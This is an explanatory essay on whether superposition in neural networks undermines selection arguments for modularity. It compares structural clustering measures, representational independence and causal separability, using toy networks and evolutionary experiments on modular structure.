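# Structural and Functional Modularity: What Superposition Shows About Modular Neural Networks

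## What is the argument from superposition against modular networks?

A neural network is modular, loosely speaking, if it divides into parts that work mostly independently of one another, as a body divides into heart, liver and lungs. Biologists and, more recently, AI researchers have argued that a long process of selection tends to produce modular systems, and that trained neural networks should therefore have modules too. But many researchers who study the insides of trained networks now think that a layer represents far more concepts than it has neurons, which is called superposition, and that a typical neuron helps to represent many unrelated things. This view seems hard to reconcile with modularity, and a common objection holds that superposition rules modules out.

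### A network small enough to draw

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers in it. A very small one might have two inputs, two neurons in the middle and two outputs. The inputs could measure how strongly a photograph shows fur and wheels, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the outputs would have to reproduce those two numbers. This task has no practical use, but it makes the middle of the network easy to inspect.

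Every input connects to both middle neurons, and each connection has a number called its weight. A middle neuron multiplies each input by the weight on its connection and adds up the products. The sum is the neuron's activation. Each output does the same with the two activations, adds a constant (the bias), and replaces any negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU. In most real networks, the middle neurons also apply something like a ReLU. Training sets the weights by gradient descent, which starts from random weights, measures the error of the outputs on many examples (the loss), and repeatedly shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers this error.

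The middle layer has two neurons, so its state at any moment is a pair of numbers, which corresponds to a point in a plane with one axis per neuron. This plane is the layer's activation space. A layer with four thousand neurons has an activation space of four thousand dimensions, but the geometry works the same way.

In the simplest setting of the weights, fur drives only the first neuron and wheels drive only the second, so fur moves the point along the first axis and wheels move it along the second. In another setting, fur raises both neurons equally, while wheels raise the first and lower the second by the same amount. A photograph with 0.8 of fur and 0.2 of wheel then gives activations of 1.0 and 0.6. Neither activation equals the amount of fur or wheel, but half their sum is 0.8 and half their difference is 0.2, so the outputs can recover both quantities exactly. Fur and wheels still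 each have a direction, and the two directions are still at right angles, but they no longer line up with the neurons.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in this way, usually as a direction in activation space. Definitions vary. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, also require that raising or lowering the feature should change the network's behaviour accordingly, and they allow features with more complicated shapes than a straight line. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. Both neurons in the second setting are polysemantic, although the network has lost no information and has as many neurons as features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use the same rotation to point out that polysemantic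 responses depend on the choice of axes, while the angles between feature directions do not.

### Why selection might favour modules

A selection argument infers a system's likely structure from the process that produced it. If evolution or gradient descent favours a certain kind of design, we can expect organisms or networks to have it before examining any particular one. A strict version of such an argument, with a proof, is called a selection theorem. The selection argument for modularity so far rests mostly on simulations and informal reasoning.

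The puzzle behind the argument comes from biology. Living things have distinct organs, but small networks evolved on a computer for one fixed task tend to have no distinct parts, so the simulations presumably leave out some condition that is present in nature. One candidate is modularly varying goals, meaning that some subtasks, or the way subtasks are combined, keep changing while other subtasks stay the same. For example, a lineage of animals may face colder winters while the terrain stays the same. If a separate part regulates heat, only that part has to adapt. If it contains a tenth of the adjustable numbers, the search for a new design covers a tenth as many dimensions, which makes this sort of search much easier. The other candidate is a connection cost, a penalty on the number or length of connections. Under this penalty, links between parts that exchange little can be removed with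 the least harm, which leaves clusters. Both proposals have some experimental support, but the results are mixed.

### Superposition, and why rare features make it pay

If we remove one of the small network's middle neurons, two features have to share a single number. Fur could raise the remaining neuron's activation by one and wheels could lower it by one, with one output giving the positive part of the activation and the other giving the negative part. The outputs are then correct for a photograph with only fur, only wheels, or neither. But if the photograph shows a dog in a car, the two contributions cancel, the activation is zero, and the outputs indicate neither fur nor wheels.

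Whether sharing a neuron between fur and wheels reduces error depends on how often the two appear together. Shi and colleagues consider two features that are each present independently with probability *p* and otherwise absent. If the neuron represents only fur and the network ignores wheels, the expected squared error is *p*. If the two features share the neuron, errors occur only when both are present, and the expected error is 2*p*². Sharing therefore gives a lower error whenever *p* is below one half. If each feature appears in one photograph in a hundred, sharing reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002, a factor of fifty. This result depends on the ReLU. Without it, the best linear readout of the shared neuron leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

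Superposition is this arrangement on a larger scale, with more features than dimensions and directions that are nearly at right angles. Because the directions overlap, one active feature shifts the value that the network reads for another, and this error is called interference. Sparse features, which are absent from most inputs, seldom interfere with one another. Many of the properties a language model might track are sparse, such as the name of one minor politician.

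*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) traces the idea of superposition to studies by Goh in 2016 and Arora and colleagues in 2018 of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model, and then to work by Olah and colleagues in 2020. The current account dates from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic with collaborators at Harvard. Earlier writers had proposed superposition as an explanation for polysemantic neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues set out to observe it in networks whose features they knew because they had made the data themselves.

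Their setup is the fur-and-wheels network with more features. Each artificial input is a list *x* of *n* numbers, the features. Each number is zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood. The network squeezes the list into *m* middle neurons, with *m* smaller than *n*, and tries to rebuild it:

*h* = *Wx*, *x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

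Here *W* is the matrix of weights, and each of its columns is the direction that represents one feature in the middle layer. *W*ᵀ is *W* with its rows and columns swapped, and *b* contains the biases. The loss is a weighted sum of the squared errors on all features, where each feature's weight is an importance that the experimenters assign.

When features were dense, meaning nearly always active, the trained networks behaved as older statistical methods would predict. Given five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions, they represented the two most important features at right angles and ignored the other three. As the features became sparser, the networks began to represent the others too, in overlapping directions. When all five were equally important and each was active on 5 per cent of inputs, their directions were spaced like the corners of a regular pentagon. A control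 network without the final ReLU never represented extra features in this way at any level of sparsity.

Elhage and colleagues explain the result as a balance between the benefit of representing one more feature and the interference it adds. They divide the expected loss by how many features are active at once. As sparsity rises, inputs with at most one active feature account for most of the total, and on those inputs the ReLU removes any interference that would push an output below zero. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive errors, so the remaining interference comes mostly from the rare inputs with several active features. A linear network can't filter interference in these ways, so the benefit of representing an extra overlapping feature never outweighs the interference it adds.

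*Toy Models of Superposition* then conjectures that a trained network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger one, in which every feature has its own neuron and very few neurons are active at a time. The paper cautions that its results come from toy models and that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### Where the hypothesis stands

That caution still applies four years later. Barez and colleagues write that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". Most researchers who study the internals of networks still work as if it were true, and they have some reason to. The main tool built on the assumption is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned dictionary. Such dictionaries have yielded millions of directions. Many respond to a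 single recognisable concept far more cleanly than individual neurons do, and some change a model's behaviour when researchers amplify or suppress them.

The person who trains the autoencoder chooses the size of its dictionary, so that size is not a count of the model's features. One dictionary for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million entries, of which about 12 million were ever used, and Shi and colleagues point out that neither figure measures how many features the model has. They also report a control experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. A good dictionary doesn't prove superposition either, since the same methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition.

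Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence still. The superposition hypothesis was proposed to explain them, but they have other possible causes. One is rotation, as in the two-neuron example. Another is chance. Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that random starting weights can put several features on the same neuron, and that some common training conditions keep them there, even when the network has more than enough neurons for its features. Some of the apparent mixing may also reflect people's readiness to see patterns. When Bolukbasi and colleagues asked people to look for patterns in the sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron of the language model BERT, they found patterns in 80 per cent of cases, compared with 82 per cent for random directions in the same space.

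Shi and colleagues define superposition by two conditions, that feature directions overlap and that one decoding procedure recovers each feature to a stated accuracy, and they propose counting how many features per dimension meet both. A count above one, for a stated list of features in a layer of a trained network, would be direct evidence and would establish superposition in that layer. Their review found no report of such a measurement. Some studies come close. For example, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found a compound word that no single neuron in an early layer of a language model picked out, but that the sum of three neurons separated almost perfectly from similar phrases. This is the pattern expected under superposition, but they did not attempt to show that the features outnumbered the neurons. Shi and colleagues list as an open problem whether superposition truly describes trained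 models or is only a useful way of treating them.

So the objection's factual premise is plausible and widely assumed, but unproven. It is still worth granting, because the objection has a more interesting weakness.

### The objection

The usual short form of the argument has two premises. The first is that, according to selection arguments, trained networks will be modular. The second is that trained networks store their features in superposition, with many features sharing the same neurons and weights. The conclusion is that trained networks are not modular and the prediction is false.

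The conclusion follows only if "modular" means the same thing throughout the argument, and it may well not. Researchers who test the selection arguments have mostly looked at wiring. They treat the network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and the sizes of the weights as link strengths, and ask whether the neurons fall into groups with strong links inside and weak links between. Superposition is a claim about directions in activation space, and overlap among directions within a layer does not obviously tell us anything about groups in the graph. For example, two networks with no connections between them would form two perfect groups, and each could still be full of superposed features.

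Even setting wiring aside, "modular" can mean more than one thing. In the rotated version of the small network, no single neuron represents fur. One can still read the value for fur without error, whatever the value for wheels, and change it without changing the value for wheels. With a single middle neuron, this is no longer possible, and a wheel can cancel the signal for fur. Both networks have polysemantic neurons, but only the second has interference. A further question is whether one could disable a whole mechanism, meaning a part of the computation that performs one identifiable operation, while the others kept working. The answer may depend on how much interference the rest of the network can tolerate and which inputs it receives.

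The choice of meaning matters to anyone who hopes to deal with part of a system separately, because superposition could rule out one way of doing so without ruling out another. AI safety researchers are interested in modularity largely because an AI system's goal might be a separate part that people could find, examine and, if necessary, replace. If the goal had its own cluster in the wiring, analyzing the weights might be enough to find it. If it had only its own direction in activation space, the clusters would not help, but people could still read the goal from the activations. Replacing the goal would require more than its own cluster or direction, because the change must not damage the system's knowledge or skills.

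## What are the three meanings of a modular network?

Researchers have no agreed definition of a modular network. Defining and quantifying modularity "remains an open problem" (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, *Clustering units in neural networks*, 2022), partly because people use the word for several properties at once. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) describes a modular system as one whose subsystems are strongly connected internally and weakly connected to each other, and adds that the subsystems are typically specialised and largely autonomous. In a body these properties mostly occur together. The heart, for example, is a distinct lump of tissue with one job, and a surgeon can replace it. A neural network can have one of these properties without the others, so each needs its own definition and measure.

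Salatiello also formally defines a network as modular if its output has the form *φ*(*m*₁(*x*), *m*₂(*x*), …), where each *m* is a module and *φ* combines their results. This definition suits networks that engineers build from separate parts. But every ordinary layer also has this form, with single neurons as the modules and the next layer as *φ*, and Salatiello counts neurons and layers as "implicit" modules. Because every network meets the definition, we can't use it to determine whether training has produced modules in a particular one.

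### Clusters in the weight graph

Structural modularity depends on the weights alone. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) measures it by treating the network as a graph of neurons, where the strength of each edge is the absolute value of a weight. This graph omits the signs of the weights, the direction of signals, the biases, and everything about the data. The next step is to divide the neurons into groups and rate the division with one of three scores.

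The *Q* score compares the weight inside the groups with the amount that chance would put there. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks* (2006), treats it as a quality to maximise over all possible divisions. *Fuzzy Overlapping Community Quality Metrics* (2015) gives it as a sum over groups, which for a weighted graph becomes:

*Q* = Σ_c [ *w_c* / *m* − (*d_c* / 2*m*)² ]

Here *m* is the total weight of all edges and *w_c* is the weight inside group *c*. The degree of a node is the total weight of its edges, and *d_c* is the sum of the degrees in the group. The squared term is the share of weight we would expect inside the group if every node kept its degree but connected at random. A division no better than chance therefore scores 0. A division into *k* equal groups with no links between them scores 1 − 1/*k*, so two such groups score 0.5.

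The normalised cut, or n-cut, adds up how much each group leaks:

n-cut = Σ_i *W*(*X_i*, rest) / vol(*X_i*)

The numerator is the weight of the edges that leave group *X_i*, and the denominator is the sum of its nodes' degrees. Low values mean strong clustering. Groups with no links between them score 0, and *k* equal groups in a graph with evenly spread weight score about *k* − 1. Filan and colleagues used twelve groups, so the corresponding value was about 11, and their fully connected networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4 before training. Finding the best division of a large graph exactly is infeasible, so they used spectral clustering, an approximate method. It sometimes returned an n-cut near zero because a few neurons had become detached from the rest. Such a value is little evidence of how clustered most of the network is, so in those cases they trained the network again.

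The clusterability score *C*, from Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, is the simplest of the three. It is the share of squared weight that lies inside clusters:

*C* = (sum of *W_ij*² where *i* and *j* are in the same cluster) / (sum of all *W_ij*²)

For *k* equal clusters chosen independently of the weights, *C* is about 1/*k*. Squaring the weights makes one strong link between clusters count for more than several weak ones. *C* varies smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can raise it during training.

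If we put the whole network into a single group, *C* is 1 and the n-cut is 0. Both are perfect scores, so these two measures are meaningful only when the number of groups is fixed. *Q*, by contrast, is 0 for a single group. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) uses an isolation score, which is the weight inside a module divided by the sum of the weight inside and the weight leaving it, averaged over modules. The paper avoids the single-group problem by setting this score to zero when a network has only one module.

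Even random weights produce some clustering if a few are much larger than the rest. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffle the weights within each layer, usually 50 times, and test whether the trained network has a lower n-cut than its shuffled copies. They call this relative clusterability. This control is sensible, but a more basic limitation remains because the weights can change while the computation stays the same. For example, multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten generally changes *C* but not the function the network computes. A neuron whose bias keeps it permanently at zero also adds edges to the graph, although it has no effect on the output.

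### Reading one variable whatever the others do

A layer has representational independence if each variable can be read correctly from its activations, whatever values the other variables take. In the strict form, each variable has its own neurons. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) uses this form, calling a representation modular if each neuron depends on at most one variable. In a linear layer, that means each neuron has at most one nonzero incoming weight. For nonlinear networks, the paper measures how much a neuron's activation reveals about one variable when all the others are known.

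The weaker form requires only that the directions be at right angles. Suppose the activations are *h* = *f* **u** + *w* **v**, where *f* is the amount of fur, *w* is the amount of wheel, and **u** and **v** are directions of length one. Projecting *h* onto **u** gives *f* + *w*(**u**·**v**). If the directions are at right angles, **u**·**v** is zero and the projection is exactly *f*. If **u**·**v** is 0.1, wheels in a photograph add 0.1*w* to the measured amount of fur. This error is called interference.

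When two features have directions in a plane, a linear reading can correct for their overlap as long as the directions are not parallel. However, the correction multiplies any noise in the activations by up to 1/sin *θ*, where *θ* is the angle between the directions. At 10 degrees, this factor is almost six. If there are more features than dimensions and each feature can vary freely, no linear reading can be exact for all of them.

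Representational independence is a property of how the network encodes its inputs. It is easily confused with statistical independence, a property of the inputs themselves, which means that the value of one variable carries no information about the value of another. Dorrell and colleagues show how far the two can diverge by studying linear networks that must reproduce their inputs with nonnegative activations while minimizing energy, defined as the sum of squared activations and weights. Such a network sometimes gives each variable its own neurons and sometimes mixes variables in the same neurons, depending mainly on the range of combinations in the data.

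When two uncorrelated variables both run from −1 to 1, a neuron that carries one of them needs a bias of 1 to stay above zero. Two such neurons have a total bias energy of 1² + 1² = 2. A mixed neuron that adds the variables needs a bias of 2 if both can be −1 together. Its bias energy is then 2² = 4, so separate neurons use less energy. If only one variable is ever nonzero at a time, the sum never falls below −1, so the mixed neuron needs a bias of only 1 and uses less energy than two separate neurons. The other energy terms cancel in this simplified case.

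The general theorem also covers correlated variables, which still get separate neurons if every combination of their extreme values occurs in the data. In one test, removing a single data point at a corner of the range switched the best representation from separate to mixed. Statistical independence alone does not guarantee separate neurons. When Dorrell and colleagues trained nonlinear networks to report two independent facts about a pixel's position, the hidden neurons specialised only under the constraints on energy and sign.

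### Removing one mechanism while the others keep working

Causal separability concerns the effects of intervening on a network. The usual test is ablation, which means setting some activations to zero and measuring what the network can still do. Golechha and colleagues ablate clusters of neurons in two ways. They switch off everything except one cluster to test whether it is sufficient for a task, and switch off only that cluster to test whether it is necessary. These tests measure functional specialization. Establishing separability also requires checking that the network can still do its other tasks.

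Neurologists' standard for this is the double dissociation, in which damage to one part of the brain impairs one ability and spares another, and damage to a different part does the reverse. A single dissociation is weaker evidence, since the unimpaired task may just be easier.

Causal modelling has its own definition of modularity. A causal model assigns each variable *x_j* a mechanism, which determines its probabilities given its direct causes, Pa_j. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) writes the effect of replacing mechanism *i* as:

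*p*(*x*₁, …, *x_N*) = *p̃*(*x_i* | Pa_i) × Π_{j≠i} *p*(*x_j* | Pa_j)

Only the factor for *x_i* changes. For example, turning on a hose may wet the ground, but it doesn't change how rain wets the ground. Any feedforward network is modular in this sense at the level of single neurons, because if we change one neuron's weights, every other neuron still follows its own formula. Causal separability also requires the other mechanisms to keep producing correct results, to within a stated error and on a stated range of inputs.

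Ablation measures damage. An alternative is to measure how much information the parts exchange, and in 2022 a group of researchers looking for a selection theorem about modularity proposed a way to do so. The obvious candidate is mutual information, the number of bits that the activations of part *B* reveal about those of part *C*:

*I*(*B*; *C*) = Σ_{b,c} *P*(*b*, *c*) log₂ [ *P*(*c* | *b*) / *P*(*c*) ]

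It fails, for example, for a network that counts the ducks and the shadows in a photograph using two tracks of neurons that never exchange a signal. If ducks cast many of the shadows in the training photographs, the two counts tend to rise together, and the duck track's activations partly predict the shadow track's. In the extreme case, where half of the photographs contain one duck with its shadow and the other half contain neither, the mutual information between the counts is one bit, the same as if one track had copied the other.

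Correlations have the same flaw, and some published measures use them. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) calculates *Q* once from the weights and once from the correlations between neurons' activities, and calls the second value functional modularity. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* compares the groups in the weights with groups in a correlation graph. Such measures are useful for describing activity, but in the extreme duck case they would tend to merge two tracks that have no effect on each other.

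Discounting the information both tracks get from the input doesn't help, because it also discounts what one track gets from the other. Suppose the input is 12, *B* divides it by three to get 4, and *C* adds that 4 to the input to get 16. *C* uses *B*'s result, but the input determines both values, so the mutual information between *B* and *C* given the input is zero. The same holds for any two parts of a network without randomness.

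The 2022 proposal was to break the link with the input by force. The experimenter runs the network on its training data and records how often *B* takes each value. On a second run, the experimenter overwrites *B* with values drawn at those frequencies but without regard to the current input, and observes *C*. The notation do(*b*) marks a value that someone has set, as opposed to one that merely occurred. The measure then becomes:

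*I*(*B* → *C*) = Σ_{b,c} *P*(*b*) *P*(*c* | do(*b*)) log₂ [ *P*(*c* | do(*b*)) / *P*_do(*c*) ]

where *P*_do(*c*) is the average of *P*(*c* | do(*b*)) over the values of *b*. In the duck network, overwriting the duck count leaves the shadow count as it was. The fraction inside the logarithm is always 1, and the measure is zero, as it should be. In the arithmetic example it is positive.

To score a whole network this way, the group suggested finding the division whose parts exchange the least information and comparing it with the average division. They had not proved that the measure was the right one and had checked it only on a thought experiment with coin tosses. They were also unsure how to handle parts that span several layers and send signals both ways, and which distribution of values to impose on *B*. Estimating probabilities over thousands of neurons at once is another obstacle. The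 proposal is best read as a precise statement of what a causal measure should capture that correlations do not.

### A rotation and a switch

Two small networks show that a network can be modular in one sense but not in another. The first is a version of the fur-and-wheels network in which one linear layer rotates the inputs by 45 degrees and the next rotates them back. Neuron 1 holds (fur − wheels)/√2 and neuron 2 holds (fur + wheels)/√2. Every weight has size 1/√2, so every squared weight is one half. If we divide the layer into two clusters, each with one input and one neuron, half of the squared weight lies inside the clusters whichever input we pair with each neuron. *C* is therefore 0.5, *Q* is 0 and the n-cut is 1, all at chance level for two clusters.

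Now describe the same activations by two other axes, one along the direction for fur and one along the direction for wheels. In these coordinates fur affects only the first axis and wheels affect only the second. The weight matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and *C* is 1. Ablation gives correspondingly different results for neurons and directions. With 0.8 of fur and 0.2 of wheels, the outputs are:

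| What the experimenter removes | Fur output | Wheel output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Neuron 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| The fur direction | 0 | 0.2 |
| The wheel direction | 0.8 | 0 |

Removing either neuron corrupts both outputs, but removing either direction deletes one output and leaves the other intact. So this network has no structural modules in the neuron basis and fails the strict test of representational independence, but it passes the weaker test and is causally separable. The network has no superposition, so chance-level clustering can arise without superposition, as polysemantic neurons can.

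A free choice of axes can also make a network look more modular than it is. If a layer has as many neurons as inputs and loses no information, using the inputs themselves as coordinates always makes its incoming weights a diagonal matrix. The rotation example is genuinely modular because the same axes also separate the outgoing weights. If the outputs were instead fur plus wheels and fur minus wheels, the incoming weights would still give *C* = 1 in these coordinates, but the outgoing weights would give 0.5.

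Neurons are an arbitrary choice of axes in a purely linear layer, but not in a layer with ReLUs, because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately. If neuron 1 had a ReLU, it would output zero whenever a photograph showed more wheel than fur, and the next layer could no longer recover the amounts of both.

In the second network, block A has 100 connections of weight 1, and one of its neurons is a switch that is either on (1) or off (0). Block B has a gate neuron and 50 working neurons. Each working neuron has a bias of −1 and two incoming connections of weight 1, one carrying its own signal between 0 and 1 and the other carrying the gate's activation, so block B also has 100 connections. One more connection of weight 1 runs from the switch in block A to the gate in block B.

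When the switch is on, the gate's 1 cancels the bias and each working neuron passes on its signal. When it is off, the bias keeps every sum at or below zero, so the ReLU outputs zero. Of the total squared weight of 201, 200 lies inside the blocks, so *C* = 200/201, or about 0.995. *Q* is also near its maximum, at 0.495 out of a possible 0.5 for two equal groups, and the n-cut is low, at about 0.01. But setting block A's activations to zero shuts down all of block B's working neurons. The biases that make this possible do not appear in the weight graph. Even strict representational independence holds before the switch and the 50 signals are combined, because each has its own neuron, yet block B is still not causally separable from block A.

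The dependence is one-way, since removing block B does not harm block A. How removing block A affects block B depends on how the experimenter removes it. Holding the switch at 1 instead of 0 would keep block B working, but block B would also run on inputs for which it should be off.

The network looks more modular on the information measure than under ablation. A switch that is on for half of the inputs carries one bit, and one that is on for nine in ten carries only 0.47 bits, however much the 50 working neurons compute. But a low score on this measure does not ensure that one part can work without the other.

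### Neurons or subspaces

The 2022 proposal already expresses some doubt that modules should be groups of neurons. It takes polysemantic neurons as a sign that the neuron basis might not be the best description of a network's computation. It considers defining modules as subspaces instead, meaning sets of directions in activation space, but describes this thinking as in its infancy.

A formal definition along these lines now exists. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, apply a matrix *T* to a layer's activations *h* and split the result into three blocks:

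*Th* = [ *z_A*, *z_B*, *z*_rest ]

Block *z_A* should serve function A, *z_B* should serve function B, and the last block holds whatever remains. The test of this split sets *z_A* to zero, converts back to ordinary activations with the inverse of *T*, and runs the network. The split counts as modular if removing *z_A* harms only function A and removing *z_B* harms only function B.

The definition has three versions, which differ in the matrices they allow for *T*. In unit-level modularity, *T* can only reorder the neurons. In orthogonal modularity, it can also rotate the space. Linear modularity allows any invertible matrix, with a limit on how unevenly it stretches different directions. Each version allows everything the previous one does, so the strictest version a network satisfies shows how it arranges the two functions. The rotation network satisfies the orthogonal version but not the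 unit-level one.

Saha and colleagues tried this on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, trained on 11 tasks from cognitive science. They reported in detail on two tasks, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and saying which of two stimuli was stronger. In networks whose neurons used softplus, a smooth relative of the ReLU, the index of double dissociation was 0.59 for groups of neurons and 0.73 for rotated subspaces. In networks that used tanh, an S-shaped function, it was 0.00 for groups of neurons and 0.08 after a search for a better grouping. Rotation raised it to 0.37 and general linear maps to 0.47. Earlier researchers had thought the tanh networks lacked modular structure.

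This is good evidence that a test on neurons can miss separable functions. But the two tasks share no computation, which makes them a favourable case, and 0.47 is well below the softplus networks' scores. The index also depends on how *T* was found. In the softplus networks, it fell from 0.73 to 0.70 when general linear maps replaced rotations, even though every rotation is a linear map.

For image and language models, Saha and colleagues instead tested whether an image's nearest neighbours in one subspace shared its style and those in another shared its content. In the image model Swin-Base, when *T* was a general linear map, images with the same style were 16 times as common among neighbours in the style subspace as among those in the content subspace. The ratio was only 1.1 when *T* could only reorder neurons. These results are evidence of selective representations, but they do not show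 that one function survives the loss of the other. Saha and colleagues name an ablation test of object recognition and texture judgement as a natural next step.

They also distinguish their definition from superposition, which concerns how features share dimensions, not whether whole computations can be separated. Superposition still limits this separation, because the blocks of *Th* have to fit within the layer's dimensions. When there are more features than dimensions, no choice of *T* can give each feature its own block, though one may still separate two large groups of features.

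## What do the selection arguments predict, and in which meaning?

The selection arguments predict different kinds of modularity, and the supporting experiments do not always measure the kind the argument predicts. For example, *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2007) requires both nearly independent structural subsystems and a specific function for each, but finding clusters in a simulated network tests only the structural requirement.

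According to *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, simulated evolution almost always produces non-modular solutions, because they are far more numerous than modular ones and usually perform better. Starting from a modular design doesn't help, because there are so many ways to connect two modules that at least one almost always raises fitness, and the modules soon merge. A selection argument for modularity therefore has to include a pressure that keeps modules separate.

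### Goals that keep changing

Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, proposed that this pressure comes from a changing environment. They evolved both logic circuits and small neural networks. Each neural network received input from a "retina" four pixels wide and two pixels high. Certain patterns on the left half counted as a left object, and certain patterns on the right half as a right object. Under the goal "L and R", the network had to output yes only if both objects were present. Under "L or R", one was enough. Both goals require the network to detect the left and right objects and then combine the two results, and they differ only in how the results are combined.

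The networks evolved by simple selection: those that answered more patterns correctly left more copies of themselves, with random mutations. When the goal stayed at "L and R", the evolved networks were not modular. When the goal alternated every few generations, Kashtan and Alon reported networks with one module for each half of the retina and a small final part that combined their answers. Only this final part had to change after each switch.

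They measured modularity with a version of *Q* that corrects for the score of randomly connected networks, so their result is structural. The match between the modules and the halves of the retina also suggests functional specialization. Their explanation, however, is about how few mutations separate a good solution to one goal from a good solution to the other. They suggest that repeated changes of goal guide the population to a region of network space where few mutations are needed, and that this region seems to correspond to modular networks. This explanation predicts clusters only if the designs that need few changes are also clustered.

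### A fixed goal with costly connections

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) doubted that changing goals could explain all the modularity in nature. Bacteria whose environments change more often tend to have more modular metabolic networks, which supports changing goals as a cause, but nobody knows how many natural environments change in a modular way, or whether they change often enough. Clune and colleagues proposed a more direct pressure. Connections take material to build and energy to use, and long ones delay signals, so selection should favour networks with fewer or shorter connections whether or not the environment changes.

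They tested this on the same retina task with the goal fixed at "L and R". Their networks had eight inputs, up to fourteen hidden neurons in three layers, and one output. Each network saw all 256 possible patterns, and its performance was the share it answered correctly. Selection depended on performance alone in one treatment and also favoured a low connection cost in the other. They calculated this cost as the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, with the neurons placed to minimise that sum. The cost affected selection only a quarter of the time, so performance mattered more. They ran each treatment 50 times, each time evolving 1,000 networks over 25,000 generations.

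In separate runs, Clune and colleagues took networks that had reached perfect performance on one goal and switched them once to the other. The main results were as follows:

| Measure | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median *Q* | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median performance | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different groups | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with one neuron that perfectly answers the left question and another that perfectly answers the right | 0% | 39% |
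| Median generations to adapt from "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "or" to "and" | 222.5 | 12 |

These results bear on more than one meaning of modularity. *Q* measures clustering. Clune and colleagues call the separation of left and right inputs functional modularity, but it shows only that the clusters match the two halves of the retina. The neurons whose output is always correct for one half, whatever appears on the other, are evidence of representational independence. Clune and colleagues did not test causal separability directly, because they did not remove one group of neurons and check that the other still worked.

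To find out why costs lead to clusters, they searched for the best-performing network at each combination of cost and *Q*. Perfect networks existed at every level of modularity, so selection for performance alone should do little to favour clusters. But the lowest-cost perfect networks were modular. Penalising the number of connections instead of their length gave similar results. The median *Q* was still 0.35 when the inputs were placed in random order, so that the left and right pixels no longer sat on opposite sides.

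Some of this clustering does not depend on how the task divides. Clune and colleagues also evolved networks to report whether any four pixels were on, which requires information from the whole retina. A connection cost again raised *Q*, though to a lower level than on the task with two halves. Even among randomly generated networks, those with lower connection costs tended to be more modular. So a high *Q* in a network trained under a connection cost is weak evidence that its clusters compute separate things.

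The faster adaptation is more interesting to anyone who wants to change one part of a system, but clustering may not be its only cause. The networks evolved under a penalty also had fewer neurons and connections, so there were fewer numbers to adjust, and the penalty still applied after the switch. A fairer test would compare clustered and tangled networks of the same size and, after the switch, apply the same penalty to both or to neither.

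### The replication that mostly failed

In 2022 the group that later proposed the causal information measure tried to replicate the retina result with alternating goals. CallumMcDougall (2022), in *Selection Theorems*, describes the group's project as research into how to measure modularity and which factors select for it. The group evolved neural networks under fixed and alternating goals, and got non-modular networks in both cases. Changing the mutation rate, the population size and how parents were chosen made no difference.

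The group qualified the failure with "mostly" because their replication was not exact. They had left out the logic circuits and used a simpler rule than the original for choosing which networks reproduced. Still, they argued that a general effect should survive such small changes.

Their main explanation was that alternating between the same two goals might not favor modularity. A modular network can adapt to many new combinations of its subtasks, but the experiment only repeated one switch. A non-modular network might need even fewer changes for that particular switch, and repeated switching would then select it. Clune and colleagues had switched their networks only once, so those networks could not become tuned to the switch. The group also considered a simpler possibility, that their program could not find modular solutions at all.

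Clune and colleagues' runs with alternating goals make the first explanation less likely. On the same retina, with mutation rules close to Kashtan and Alon's, alternating goals produced about as much modularity as a connection cost did. The effect was weaker when the goals changed too slowly, and combining alternating goals with a connection cost gave higher *Q* than either alone. So repeated switching does not always favour tuned tangles, and some detail of the 2022 program may be responsible for its result. The more the effect depends on such details, the less reason there is to expect it in a system that evolved or trained under different conditions.

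The group proposed a test that would rule out tuning. The experimenter would draw each goal at random from a large set with the same subtasks and never use one twice, instead of alternating between two goals. For example, a network could learn to recognise two handwritten digits, *M*₁ and *M*₂, and report *a* × *M*₁ + *b* × *M*₂, while the experimenter changes *a* and *b* during training without telling the network their values. Recognising the digits would always be useful, but the network would never face the same switch between goals twice. The test would also use gradient descent on a larger network, whereas the retina experiments used evolutionary algorithms on networks with a couple of dozen neurons. The group listed it among experiments for others to run, along with a repeat of the logic-circuit experiment using Kashtan's original code.

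### A neuron for each variable

Dorrell and colleagues proved exactly when the most energy-efficient code gives each input variable, or source, its own neurons. Their theorem is about representations, and it doesn't assume a changing environment or a connection cost.

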